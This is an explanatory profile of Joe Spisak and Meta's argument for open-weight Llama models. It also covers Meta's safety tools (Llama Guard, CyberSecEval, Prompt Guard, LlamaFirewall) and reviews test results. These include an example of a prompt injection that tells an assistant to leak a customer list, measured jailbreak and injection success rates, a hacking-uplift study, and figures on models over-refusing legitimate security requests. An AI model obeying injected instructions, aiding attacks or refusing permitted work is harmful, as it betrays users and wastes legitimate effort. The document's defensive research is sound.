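# Joe Spisak and Meta's case for open Llama models and open safety tools

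## Joe Spisak's work at PyTorch, Meta and Reflection AI

Joe Spisak is a product manager who has worked on PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use to build their models, and on Llama, the family of language models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, began releasing in February 2023. The Llama models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Users of a closed model can only send it requests over the internet. Spisak regularly argued on Meta's behalf for releasing models this way, and for giving away tools that make products built on them safer. He now does a similar job at Reflection AI, a younger company in New York that also releases open-weight models.

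A product manager works out what a product should do and for whom, and carries requests between users and engineers, so Spisak knows firsthand what developers asked for and how Meta handled releases. When he talks about the models' safety, he is mostly reporting his colleagues' results.

### PyTorch and its foundation

Spisak studied electrical engineering and then business and finance. He spent about a decade in the semiconductor industry, part of it at Intel, and led a deep-learning product team at Amazon. By September 2018 he was at Facebook. An O'Reilly conference programme lists him as product manager there for PyTorch and for ONNX, a file format for moving models between frameworks.

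A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on large tables of numbers. To train one, a computer works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would improve the output, changes the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Researchers using PyTorch write the network as ordinary Python code. PyTorch records each operation as it runs, then works backwards through the record to calculate the adjustments. Theano, an older framework, made researchers define the whole calculation before running any of it. With PyTorch, they could change a network halfway through an experiment and debug it like any other program.

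Meta's researchers started PyTorch in 2016 because they wanted a single tool for both experiments and finished products. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022), about 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch by September 2022, and more than 80% of researchers submitting to the main machine-learning conferences used it.

Spisak described his part in PyTorch in *Bridging AI & Science*, a November 2023 podcast interview with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers. In early 2018, he and Soumith Chintala, PyTorch's lead maintainer, discussed how to handle the fast-moving and somewhat disorderly research community that had grown up around the library. They decided to build as little as possible in areas where outsiders were still experimenting, and to add new features to the core only after they had proved useful in separate projects.

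Early versions of PyTorch broke users' programs without notice. After users complained, the team adopted a rule of warning them one release before making a change. When PyTorch needed a way to display training runs, Spisak's side worked with the Google team behind TensorBoard, an existing display tool, so that it no longer depended on Google's own framework. Afterwards he took half a dozen bottles of Scotch to Mountain View. He also worked on a master's course at Georgia Tech, whose materials the team later gave away, and he helped teach a beginners' class in PyTorch in November 2020, according to MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*.

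Spisak never found a good way to measure whether any of this was working. He told Weights & Biases that citations in research papers were easy to count, but companies do not publish the code they run in production, so every measure of an open project's success is a proxy. Llama's download figures are also a proxy.

Spisak says he helped lead PyTorch for five years. His whole first stay at Meta lasted about that long, so the figure probably includes a later period when his main job was elsewhere.

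On 12 September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board. The Linux Foundation (2022) cited the benefits of a neutral home, which probably appealed to Meta's competitors, who had built products on a library that one rival controlled. The board took over business matters and marketing, but little changed for programmers, because the existing maintainers kept control of the code and the licence stayed the same. Meta also promised to keep investing in PyTorch and using it.

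Neither announcement names Spisak. His speaker biographies credit him with taking PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, and the one for the 2024 PyTorch Conference says that he and his team did it. A profile on The Org, a website that lists company staff, also has him on the foundation's board. Meta made no comparable transfer of Llama while he spoke for it. The company owned the models, wrote the licence and decided whether to release each new one.

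### From the science teams to Llama

Spisak next led AI for Science at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, according to his Product School biography. His teams worked on proteins, mathematical proof, and Open Catalyst, a project that uses neural networks to search for cheap materials to replace platinum in making hydrogen. In 2023 he still called this kind of science the most underrated part of the field.

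People from Spisak's mathematics team built the first Llama, but he described it as their side project, and he left for Google at about the time they were building it. The team included Guillaume Lample and others who later left to start the French AI company Mistral. In July 2024, on the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Spisak recalled that they did their official research by day and scraped together spare computing power at night to train the language model that became Llama 1.

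Spisak worked briefly on generative AI at Google. He told Weights & Biases that releasing work openly was harder there. People at Google built something and then asked whether to open it, he said, while people at Meta assumed from the start that they would. He added that this was only his own experience.

Spisak returned to Meta in July 2023, the month the company released Llama 2. He has said that Llama 2 was already out and that he was working on Llama 3, having skipped a generation. He promoted Llama 2 and looked after the developers who used it, but he did not lead its development. He called the Llama 2 paper, which was other people's work, a masterpiece.

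Spisak's title in 2024 was product director and head of open source in Meta's generative AI group. Introducing an interview with him, Sequoia Capital called him the leader of the team behind Llama, a bigger role than his title suggested. In the interview, he named two colleagues who had led the writing of the Llama 3 paper and referred listeners to its long list of contributors.

These are the releases he worked on or spoke for:

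- **July 2023, Llama 2.** Meta released it as he arrived.
- **December 2023, Purple Llama.** This was a project of free safety tools and tests for developers.
- **April 2024, Llama 3.** It came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Spisak later called the pair an appetizer. By his account the small one was far better than the largest Llama 2, mainly because Meta had trained it on about seven times as much data.
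- **July 2024, Llama 3.1.** The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Spisak considered it to be in the same class as the best closed models of the time. New safety filters came with it.
- **October 2025, OpenEnv.** Meta built this one with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It is a shared collection of controlled environments in which developers can train and run AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. Spisak is the first-listed author of the announcement, Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025).

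Llama had been downloaded hundreds of millions of times by the autumn of 2024, according to the summary of Spisak's talk at The AI Conference, "Llama, Open intelligence for all".

### The move to Reflection AI

Spisak left Meta during the winter of 2025–26 for Reflection AI, where he is vice president of product and head of open source. The OpenEnv announcement of 23 October 2025 suggests that he was still at Meta then. On 7 April 2026 he gave a keynote, *Community Led Open Source RL*, under his Reflection title at PyTorch Conference Europe in Paris. His biography in the programme still began by calling him a product director at Meta, so the move was perhaps recent.

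His subjects have not changed much. In May 2026 he was on the panel for a question session about a new version of PyTorch, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *May Newsletter*. In June a committee that included both Reflection and Meta's PyTorch group took over coordinating OpenEnv, and Spisak again co-wrote the announcement, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). On 30 September he was due to make the case for open models at CoreWeave's conference session *Why Reflection AI Is Making the Open Intelligence Bet*. Five days later Reflection presented its first open model, Beam, which Forlini (2026) covered for Fortune in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

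Spisak's 2024 biographies also describe him as an angel (a private investor in young companies) and an adviser to a list of firms in the industry, without saying which role he had at each. Some of these firms, such as Lightning AI, which builds on PyTorch, stand to gain if open tools and models do well. But the list also includes Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, so not all of his interests at that time favored open models.

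Spisak had ties to Reflection before he worked there. According to the undated profile on The Org, he advised the company while he was still at Meta and is a limited partner in Sequoia Capital, meaning an investor in the firm's funds. Sequoia has backed Reflection since 2024, and it lists Stephanie Zhan, one of the two hosts who interviewed Spisak that July, among the partners responsible for the investment. Depending on which fund he is in, he may have had an indirect stake in Reflection before he joined. Any such stake can hardly explain his views, since he was working on open software years before Reflection existed. But his arguments for open models in 2026 also support his employer's product.

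### Weights, fine-tuning and the meaning of "open"

With each Llama release, Meta mainly gave away a file containing a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate its output. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. They encode nearly everything the model can do, as well as its tendency to refuse some requests.

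The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, too much for any single graphics processor available at the time. The 8-billion-weight version takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. By late 2023, phone chip makers had the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 running on high-end phones. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces a model of that size to 3.5 gigabytes.

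Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using over 16,000 graphics processors, but a downloader needs only enough hardware to run the model. They can run it offline, without sharing their data with anyone. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Spisak said that by November 2023 Hugging Face had some 11,000 modified versions of Llama, including Chinese and German ones and at least one for talking about fashion.

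Fine-tuning can require very few computing resources. In one common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose the weights in one layer of a model form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as W.

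With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers reach them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company can filter those requests, alter the model or close an account, but it has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through an API, but Spisak complained to Sequoia Capital that customers of many such services never receive the resulting LoRA weights. He described these customers as being "held hostage", because they have handed over their data but can't take the result elsewhere and must keep paying the same company to run it.

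He has also conceded that an API is much easier to use. A company that runs its own 70-billion-parameter model needs engineers who know how to do it efficiently, and some companies have found they were spending more on an open model than an API would have cost.

Spisak and Meta usually call Llama "open source". Strictly, that term means software or a model under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. PyTorch meets that definition, but Llama 2 does not, because its licence came with conditions and an acceptable use policy. Users also had to apply for access and wait, which Spisak said drove him crazy. Meta also kept back the training data, partly for competitive reasons, as he acknowledged to Weights & Biases. Outsiders can therefore test Llama's weights however they like but cannot check what the model learned from, so "open-weight" is the more accurate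 name. The lack of information gets worse as other people modify the models. A company that picks one of the thousands of altered Llamas often cannot find out what data went into it, and Spisak counted this among the biggest obstacles to using them.

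## Spisak's argument for releasing models and safety tools openly

Spisak gave most of his reasons in two long podcast interviews. Weights & Biases spoke to him in November 2023 and Sequoia Capital in July 2024, two days after Meta released Llama 3.1. He was answering questions as they came up, so his points about safety are scattered among points about business. Put in order and in their strongest form, they make this argument:

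1. When a model is public, outsiders attack it and publish what they find, and its maker can fix those flaws in the current version or the next. Spisak made this point in both interviews.
2. Software becomes more secure when anyone can inspect it, because people find bugs and deliver fixes sooner. His example, again in both interviews, was Linux.
3. Companies disagree about what counts as harmful, so each one needs safety tools that it can adapt to its own policy. He said this to Weights & Biases.
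4. The field has no agreed way to measure safety, and it can set standards only if everyone can run the same tests. This also comes from the Weights & Biases interview.
5. Therefore, a company that wants AI products to be safe should release its models, its safety tools and its tests.

Outside testing and the Linux example are reasons to release a model, but the points about differing policies and shared tests are only reasons to release tools. A company could accept those last two points and still keep its main model closed. Spisak's conclusion also depends on the benefits of release outweighing the harm people do with the weights, as he believes they do.

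Spisak's most detailed example of outside help is older than Llama. Meta had released collections of harmful posts, including one of hateful memes, for researchers to practise on. He told Sequoia Capital that outsiders published their models in PyTorch, Meta tried them internally, and the results improved from week to week. Meta then used some of this work to keep harmful content off its platforms. Outsiders did improve a safety system, but they did it with a dataset Meta had released, so the example supports publishing tests more than publishing weights.

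Spisak said that with Llama, researchers were "banging on our models" and writing papers about their biases and how to manipulate them. People can also jailbreak a closed chatbot by typing into it, but people with the weights can make unlimited attempts and examine the calculations inside the model. The case for open weights over a public chatbot depends on how much this extra access helps.

Spisak's comparison with Linux was about trust as well as bugs. In 2023 he said that Linux users can check the system for themselves, while Windows users have to rely on a "paternalistic" owner to make sure everything is okay. Still, he said in both interviews that there was a place for both open and closed systems. The Linux comparison works only if people can find and repair faults in model weights much as they do in source code.

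Spisak's point that companies need different safety policies is easier to accept. He said nearly everyone would call a request for bomb-making instructions unsafe, but that there is a large gray area, and Meta's rules might not suit Amazon. For example, a medical service and a homework helper for children would probably want different rules about drug doses. Spisak wanted a framework that let each company use its own policy.

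He also wanted common standards, and Meta was working on them with MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks. He pointed out that a developer who adapts someone else's model may not know whether the result is safe. When Meta announced Purple Llama the next month, he said it would work with members of the AI Alliance, a new industry group that Meta was helping to lead, and with others such as Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023). Axios' newsletter that day quoted him calling the cybersecurity risks of language models "a pervasive problem". Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) described the aim as leveling the playing field for developers.

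Standard tests are in some tension with policies that vary by company. A shared test can measure how often two models write insecure code, but it can't set one pass mark for both if their makers disagree about what is acceptable. Spisak seems to have wanted companies to use the same measurements and decide for themselves what to do about the results.

### The model as a kernel

Spisak told Weights & Biases that he had come to think of a language model as the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls the hardware and that all other programs depend on. He compared things that developers build around a model to other parts of the operating system. Databases that the model can look things up in are like the file system, and trust and safety is like antivirus software.

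In Spisak's account, safety is partly something developers add to a model. Meta did train Llama's chat models to refuse some requests, and Spisak told Sequoia Capital that a lot of safety work had gone into the later stages of training Llama 3.1. But he also saw a wide gap between an impressive open model and a product that a company could responsibly offer to the public, and he talked about giving developers safety tools along with the weights because he wanted to help them close it.

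By July 2024, Spisak had a practical reason for keeping the model and its safety tools separate. He compared model development to a train that new features can board when they are ready, and said this was much easier when the features were separate components. Meta was already working this way on safety. It had released two filters, Prompt Guard and a new version of Llama Guard, alongside Llama 3.1, and could keep improving them without changing the core model, which he said was much more difficult. If outsiders find a new jailbreak, a developer can therefore install a better filter without waiting months for the next Llama, although the filter protects only the products in which it is installed.

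He brought these components into his conference talks. According to its abstract, his 2024 talk at The AI Conference would show developers how to use "system level safety components". AI Council's *Innovating with Open Generative AI* lists his colleague Amit Sangani as the speaker for a similar talk that covered Purple Llama. Safety was a fairly small part of the pitch. In an hour-long workshop in August 2024, Spisak spent about five minutes on safety practices and red teaming, according to the timestamps in The Rundown AI's *Llama 3 Expert Session with Meta's Joe Spisak* (2024). He spent more of the hour on what Llama could do and how to run it.

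### Control, languages and Meta's own gain

Spisak advised founders to use open models mainly because these models give them control. He told Sequoia Capital that a startup's advantage lies in its data and its contact with users, so it should own the model it builds on them. The startup can then alter the weights, shrink the model, or answer simple questions on a phone and send hard ones to a larger model in the cloud.

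Spisak also said in 2023 that companies were running Llama in their own data centers to keep control of their data. He had met the technology chief of a medical company who was using Llama to summarize patient records, some of them 500 pages long.

He also argued that openness helps with languages. Translating the training data isn't enough to support French, because people speak it differently in Quebec, France and Cameroon. Meta can't easily cover all these varieties itself, but people in each place can adapt an open model.

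Open release also served Meta's own interest. Meta doesn't sell a cloud service, and Spisak said its business didn't depend on earning money from the model directly. It earns money from products such as Instagram and WhatsApp, which improve when the model does. He expected models to become a commodity. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made much the same case that July, writing that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would closed providers' revenue. Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg also wanted to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI.

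Most of these reasons are commercial. Owning the weights protects a customer from being tied to one supplier, and wide adoption helps Meta set the standard. Running a model privately makes the customer's data safer but doesn't make the model's answers less harmful. Work on other languages has both commercial and safety benefits. Spisak warned in 2023 that a slight error in another language could make a model produce output its makers never intended, so local speakers can help catch harmful output as well as make the product more useful. Outsiders' contributions also help Meta in both ways, since they include free red teaming.

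### The case at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B

The release of Llama 3.1 405B was a harder test of this reasoning because, by Spisak's account, the model rivaled the best closed ones. He called it a "massive teacher for other models". In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers to many questions, and the small model can then do much of the same work at far lower cost. Meta had done this itself when it trained its smaller Llama 3.1 models partly on millions of synthetic examples, many of which came from the 405B.

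Few others could have built such a teacher model. Spisak wouldn't say what Llama 3 had cost, only that it was very expensive, and he saw little sense in a startup training its own model from scratch. Academics wanted the model too, and Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, kept texting Spisak to ask when he could use it.

Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia hosts, asked what the primary argument against open-sourcing had been. Spisak said people at Meta had discussed whether to hand their technology to rivals, but he did not mention misuse. He wasn't too worried about competition because Meta was moving so fast.

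Meta executives had discussed misuse before. Goldman reported that when they debated releasing Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, they asked what would happen if someone hijacked the model for a hacking spree, and how Meta could ever charge for something it had given away. Perhaps the company regarded the safety question as settled by 2024. Spisak may also have thought Huang was asking about business, since she is an investor and had just asked what Meta stood to gain. Still, Huang had invited him to give the best case against the most powerful release he had worked on, and he gave a commercial argument.

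### The licences and the phrase "open source"

Meta attached conditions to Llama 2 beyond the application for access and the acceptable use policy. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explained when the model came out that users needed Meta's permission to put it in products with 700 million or more monthly users. Goldman reported that Meta meant this limit mainly for its large competitors. OpenSource Connections' *Is Llama 2 open source?* (2023) pointed out that users also could not use Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models.

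Spisak disliked the steps required to get access to the models more than the rules for using them. In 2023 he described one check by Meta and another by Hugging Face, and said he was working to simplify access. But he thought the use policy was good to have, and that nothing in the licence kept Meta from getting the technology into everyone's hands.

With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using outputs to train other models. Spisak said there were many meetings with Zuckerberg about the change. He presented it as freeing developers from the kind of rules that closed models have, though Meta had put a similar rule on Llama 2. He said users of closed models were unsure what they could do with the outputs and sometimes used them "slightly unscrupulously". After the change, Nvidia and Amazon began building distillation recipes and services for generating training data.

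The change did not satisfy people who use "open source" in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, had already rejected Llama 2's licence in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. An open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of endeavor, but Meta's limited very large companies and forbade some uses. A post on the initiative's forum, *Case-in-Point*, called the Llama 3.1 licence only slightly different.

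The Open Source Initiative complained again in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, because Meta had since excluded people in the European Union. In a reply on the initiative's forum, a commenter quoted the Llama 4 licence's exclusion, which applies to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text).

Some critics liked what Meta was doing and objected only to the name. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reported that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, praised the Llama 2 licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company in the same post of spreading misinformation about it. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, took a similar view in *Open Source AI and the Llama 2 Kerfuffle* (Williams, 2023). The investor Erica Brescia replied there that the definition of open source might have to change, because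 otherwise companies that wanted to be fairly open would stop trying to meet it.

Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, defended the limits to The Verge as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the possible costs to Meta's business, according to the copy in techyes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the critics reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only good way to hear music. He said only a handful of scientific or low-performing models would meet the critics' definition.

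Clegg had a point about training data, which almost no leading developer publishes. But the initiative's original complaint was about the licence, and Meta could have fixed that without releasing any data. It later did so for at least one model, Muse Glimmer, which it released in September 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Willison (2026) called this a step up from Meta's earlier terms.

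Most of Spisak's safety argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because researchers can attack a model whether or not its licence meets the open source definition. The use policy he valued is more of a problem for him, because the definition rules out restrictions on fields of use. A licence that forbids harmful uses therefore can't be open source in the strict sense.

### His case since 2025

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Spisak said that Zuckerberg was "pretty committed" to open-sourcing Llama, but also said "never say never". A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025).

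Spisak continued to argue for openness in late 2025, while still at Meta, when he welcomed Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many computers, into the PyTorch Foundation. He said developers would now have a shared set of tools "without the friction of proprietary systems", according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*.

Spisak's subject at Reflection has been who controls AI. SXSW London's *Open Models, Open Future* (2026) announced a June conversation between him and Mary Hubbard of WordPress about developing AI "without concentrated control". In their abstract, the organizers reject a choice between closed Western companies and Chinese open models. His September session at CoreWeave is about keeping AI accessible to everyone, according to its abstract. Reflection's chief executive says that people can own intelligence only if it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s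 first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Spisak told founders something similar about owning their weights. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, a day after Meta released a larger open model (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

Spisak raised a similar concern about control in 2024, when he said Meta didn't want AI to become a completely closed environment. Competition from Chinese open models is a newer theme. Neither 2026 abstract mentions red teaming or safety tools, but abstracts are short and organizers often write them, so the omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind about either.

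## How Meta's open safety tools work and what tests found

Meta launched Purple Llama on 7 December 2023 with two main downloads for developers. Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate model that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe under a written policy. CyberSecEval is a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps people attack computers. In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, and Meta chose purple because it wanted to do both. It named more than 20 partners, including AMD, IBM and Google Cloud, and worked with Papers With Code and HELM, two public collections of model results, to include the tests in them.

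Spisak did not oversell the tests. He told Axios that there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating these models.

Meta's researchers built the tools, and Spisak is not an author of either launch paper. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) thank him and nine others for product, technical or organizational support. A separate security team made CyberSecEval, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*.

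### One request through the system

In 2024 Meta added two more filters, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. Suppose a shop has an assistant built on Llama, and an employee asks it to read a supplier's web page and write a short program that collects the prices. With every filter installed, the request goes through these steps:

1. Prompt Guard labels the employee's message and the web page as benign, jailbreak or injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a line on the web page telling it to send someone the shop's customer list.
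2. Llama Guard compares the request with the developer's policy.
3. The model answers, or refuses if its training leads it to.
4. Llama Guard checks the answer, because a harmless question can still get a harmful reply.
5. Code Shield scans the program for insecure code.

Code Shield, the last step, is quick. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that the first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and that a closer scan, needed in about a tenth of cases, takes about 300. They recommend running Prompt Guard on every outside document but let developers decide whether to run it on users' own messages.

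Developers also choose whether to block a request, log it or show a warning when a filter flags something. They can turn on Llama Guard for only some kinds of harm, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama Stack, a set of common interfaces that Meta proposed in July 2024 for building on Llama, gives applications a standard way to call the filters before and after they call the model.

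### How Llama Guard applies a policy

Inan and colleagues made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. Its policy covered six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

Meta's researchers took prompts for the training data from a dataset that Anthropic had published and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and reply. This produced 13,997 examples, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. Some categories had few examples. Only 89 prompts concerned self-harm, so the test for that category probably used about two dozen.

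Llama Guard receives the policy as text each time it runs, along with the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's question is safe, but the assistant's answer counts as criminal planning.

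A developer can therefore change the policy by editing its text to delete a category, describe a new one or add a few examples. A model trained on six fixed categories might ignore the new text and keep using the old rules. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe".

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, a number from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. A developer can usually raise one while lowering the other by changing how confident the filter must be before it flags something. The area summarizes performance across all those confidence levels.

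| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's own tests gave Llama Guard an advantage because it was the only one of the three tools trained on the policy they used. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, is a fairer comparison because none of the three was trained on it. Llama Guard still scored highest on ToxicChat, but much lower than on Meta's tests.

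The evidence that developers can change the policy is encouraging but limited. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when descriptions and examples were added. The first score was already close to the others, so the two policies were probably quite similar. The result is therefore little help in judging whether a hospital could get the model to follow very different rules about drug doses, which is the kind of flexibility Spisak wanted. Developers can fine-tune the model for larger changes. With a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it.

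Even a good filter can raise mostly false alarms. Here is an invented example. A service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones:

precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the alarms are wrong, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. If the filter wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless requests, there would be 99 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be right. Test sets tend to hide this problem. Almost half the prompts in Llama Guard's own data were harmful, and on an evenly split set, about 95% of the original filter's alarms would be right.

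### CyberSecEval's two original tests

CyberSecEval tests whether models write insecure code, using mistakes that programmers have already made. Bhatt and colleagues wrote rules to detect 189 patterns of insecure code, covering 50 known types of bad practice, and used them to search public code in eight programming languages. Where a rule matched, they gave a model the ten lines before the mistake and had it continue, or they asked it in plain English for similar code. They then ran the same rules on the model's output.

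Seven models from Meta and OpenAI wrote insecure code in 30% of these tests on average. The models that were better at coding tended to do so more often, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure practices in their training data. Every test comes from a place where someone had already written insecure code, so the 30% is not a rate for everyday programming. When the team checked a sample by hand, 96% of the code that the rules flagged was insecure, but the rules had caught only 79% of the insecure code.

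The other original test measures how often models comply with requests for help with cyberattacks. Meta's security specialists wrote fragments of requests. The team combined these and used a language model to expand them into 1,000 prompts, which cover ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Two other models judged whether each answer would help an attacker. On average, the tested models complied with just over half of the requests (the paper gives both 52% and 53%).

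It's hard to know how bad that was, because some of the fragments introduce the user as a security tester or ask for a benign example, and a professional might reasonably want an answer. To address this, the team also measured how often models refused legitimate requests in the next version.

### Prompt injection and Willison's criticism

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the launch had neglected prompt injection, which he considered the most important security problem. He found that Meta's material mentioned it only once, in a guide to responsible use, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak. The difference matters because the user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of an injection. A filter that looks only for harmful content could miss an instruction to forward somebody's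 email, because its wording isn't offensive.

Willison thought preventing prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's tests. He suspected Meta had said little about the problem because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

Meta's researchers soon said something similar, calling defense against injection an unsolved problem in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). They had added tests of 15 injection techniques that April, and reported that between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, although their results section gives the lowest rate as 17.1%. Many of these tests involve a user trying to override a developer's instructions, so they cover more than the hidden instructions that worried Willison.

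The second version also tested whether models would comply with requests to misuse an attached code interpreter, a tool that runs the code they write. They complied with 13% to 47% of these requests. Average compliance on the original attack test fell to 28% with a newer group of models. Most models refused fewer than 15% of legitimate security requests, but one version of Code Llama refused 70%, so low compliance with attackers can simply mean a model refuses too much.

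Prompt Guard followed in July 2024, as part of Meta's new safety layer for developers. Wan and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks from outside its training data, and it caught 97.5% of them while wrongly flagging 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught 71.4% of injections hidden in documents, with a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers advised developers to fine-tune it on their own traffic before relying on it. Meta also corrected its description. By early 2025 it was defining injection as the use of untrusted outside data to make a model carry out unintended instructions, according to a copy of the project's documentation kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

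Meta responded to the substance of Willison's complaint within about eight months. But its filter misses more than a quarter of known injection techniques, so it does not solve the problem, especially when an attacker can keep trying.

### CyberSecEval 3 and help for human attackers

For the third version, also from July 2024, Wan and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The team removed the model's moderation and randomly assigned which machine each person attacked first.

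With the model, novices completed 22% more stages of the attack and saved about nine minutes per stage. Experts completed 6% fewer stages. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack, so Meta's team concluded that any benefit was marginal and inconsistent.

The experiment is decent evidence against a dramatic effect from that model in 2024, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, and a 22% gain would be meaningful if it were real. Participants always used the model in the second hour, so they may have improved just from practice. On the other hand, some ran short of time in that hour.

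Other tests in the same version gave similar results. In 85 attempts at a simulated ransomware attack without human help, Llama models found open services on the network but failed to exploit any. Human graders gave the 405B model 2.62 out of 5 for writing deceptive messages, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. The targets were other language models, so real people might have reacted differently.

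The 405B model failed 22% of the prompt-injection tests and the 8B model failed 19%, about the same as competing models. When Llama Guard 3 checked both inputs and outputs, the 405B model complied with about half as many requests for help with attacks, but 10% of borderline legitimate requests were refused. When it checked only outputs, 2% were refused. The tests used models from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, and the hacking results in particular don't show what current models can do.

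### LlamaFirewall and recent comparisons

By 2025 developers were giving models tools and letting them act on emails and web pages, which made injection more dangerous. That April, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) presented *LlamaFirewall*, a combined system for such agents that they said Meta was already using in its own products. It includes a new Prompt Guard and Code Shield, and an experimental part called AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check the agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal.

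In Meta's tests, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. AlignmentCheck alone caught 83% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that developers could use the system with any model, open or closed, that lets them add security checks.

Meta rebuilt Llama Guard on each new generation of Llama. *TRACE* (2026) lists the 2025 version, Llama Guard 4, at 12 billion parameters. It reads images as well as text, and its categories follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). So Spisak's hope for common standards partly came true, in the hazards that the filters screen for.

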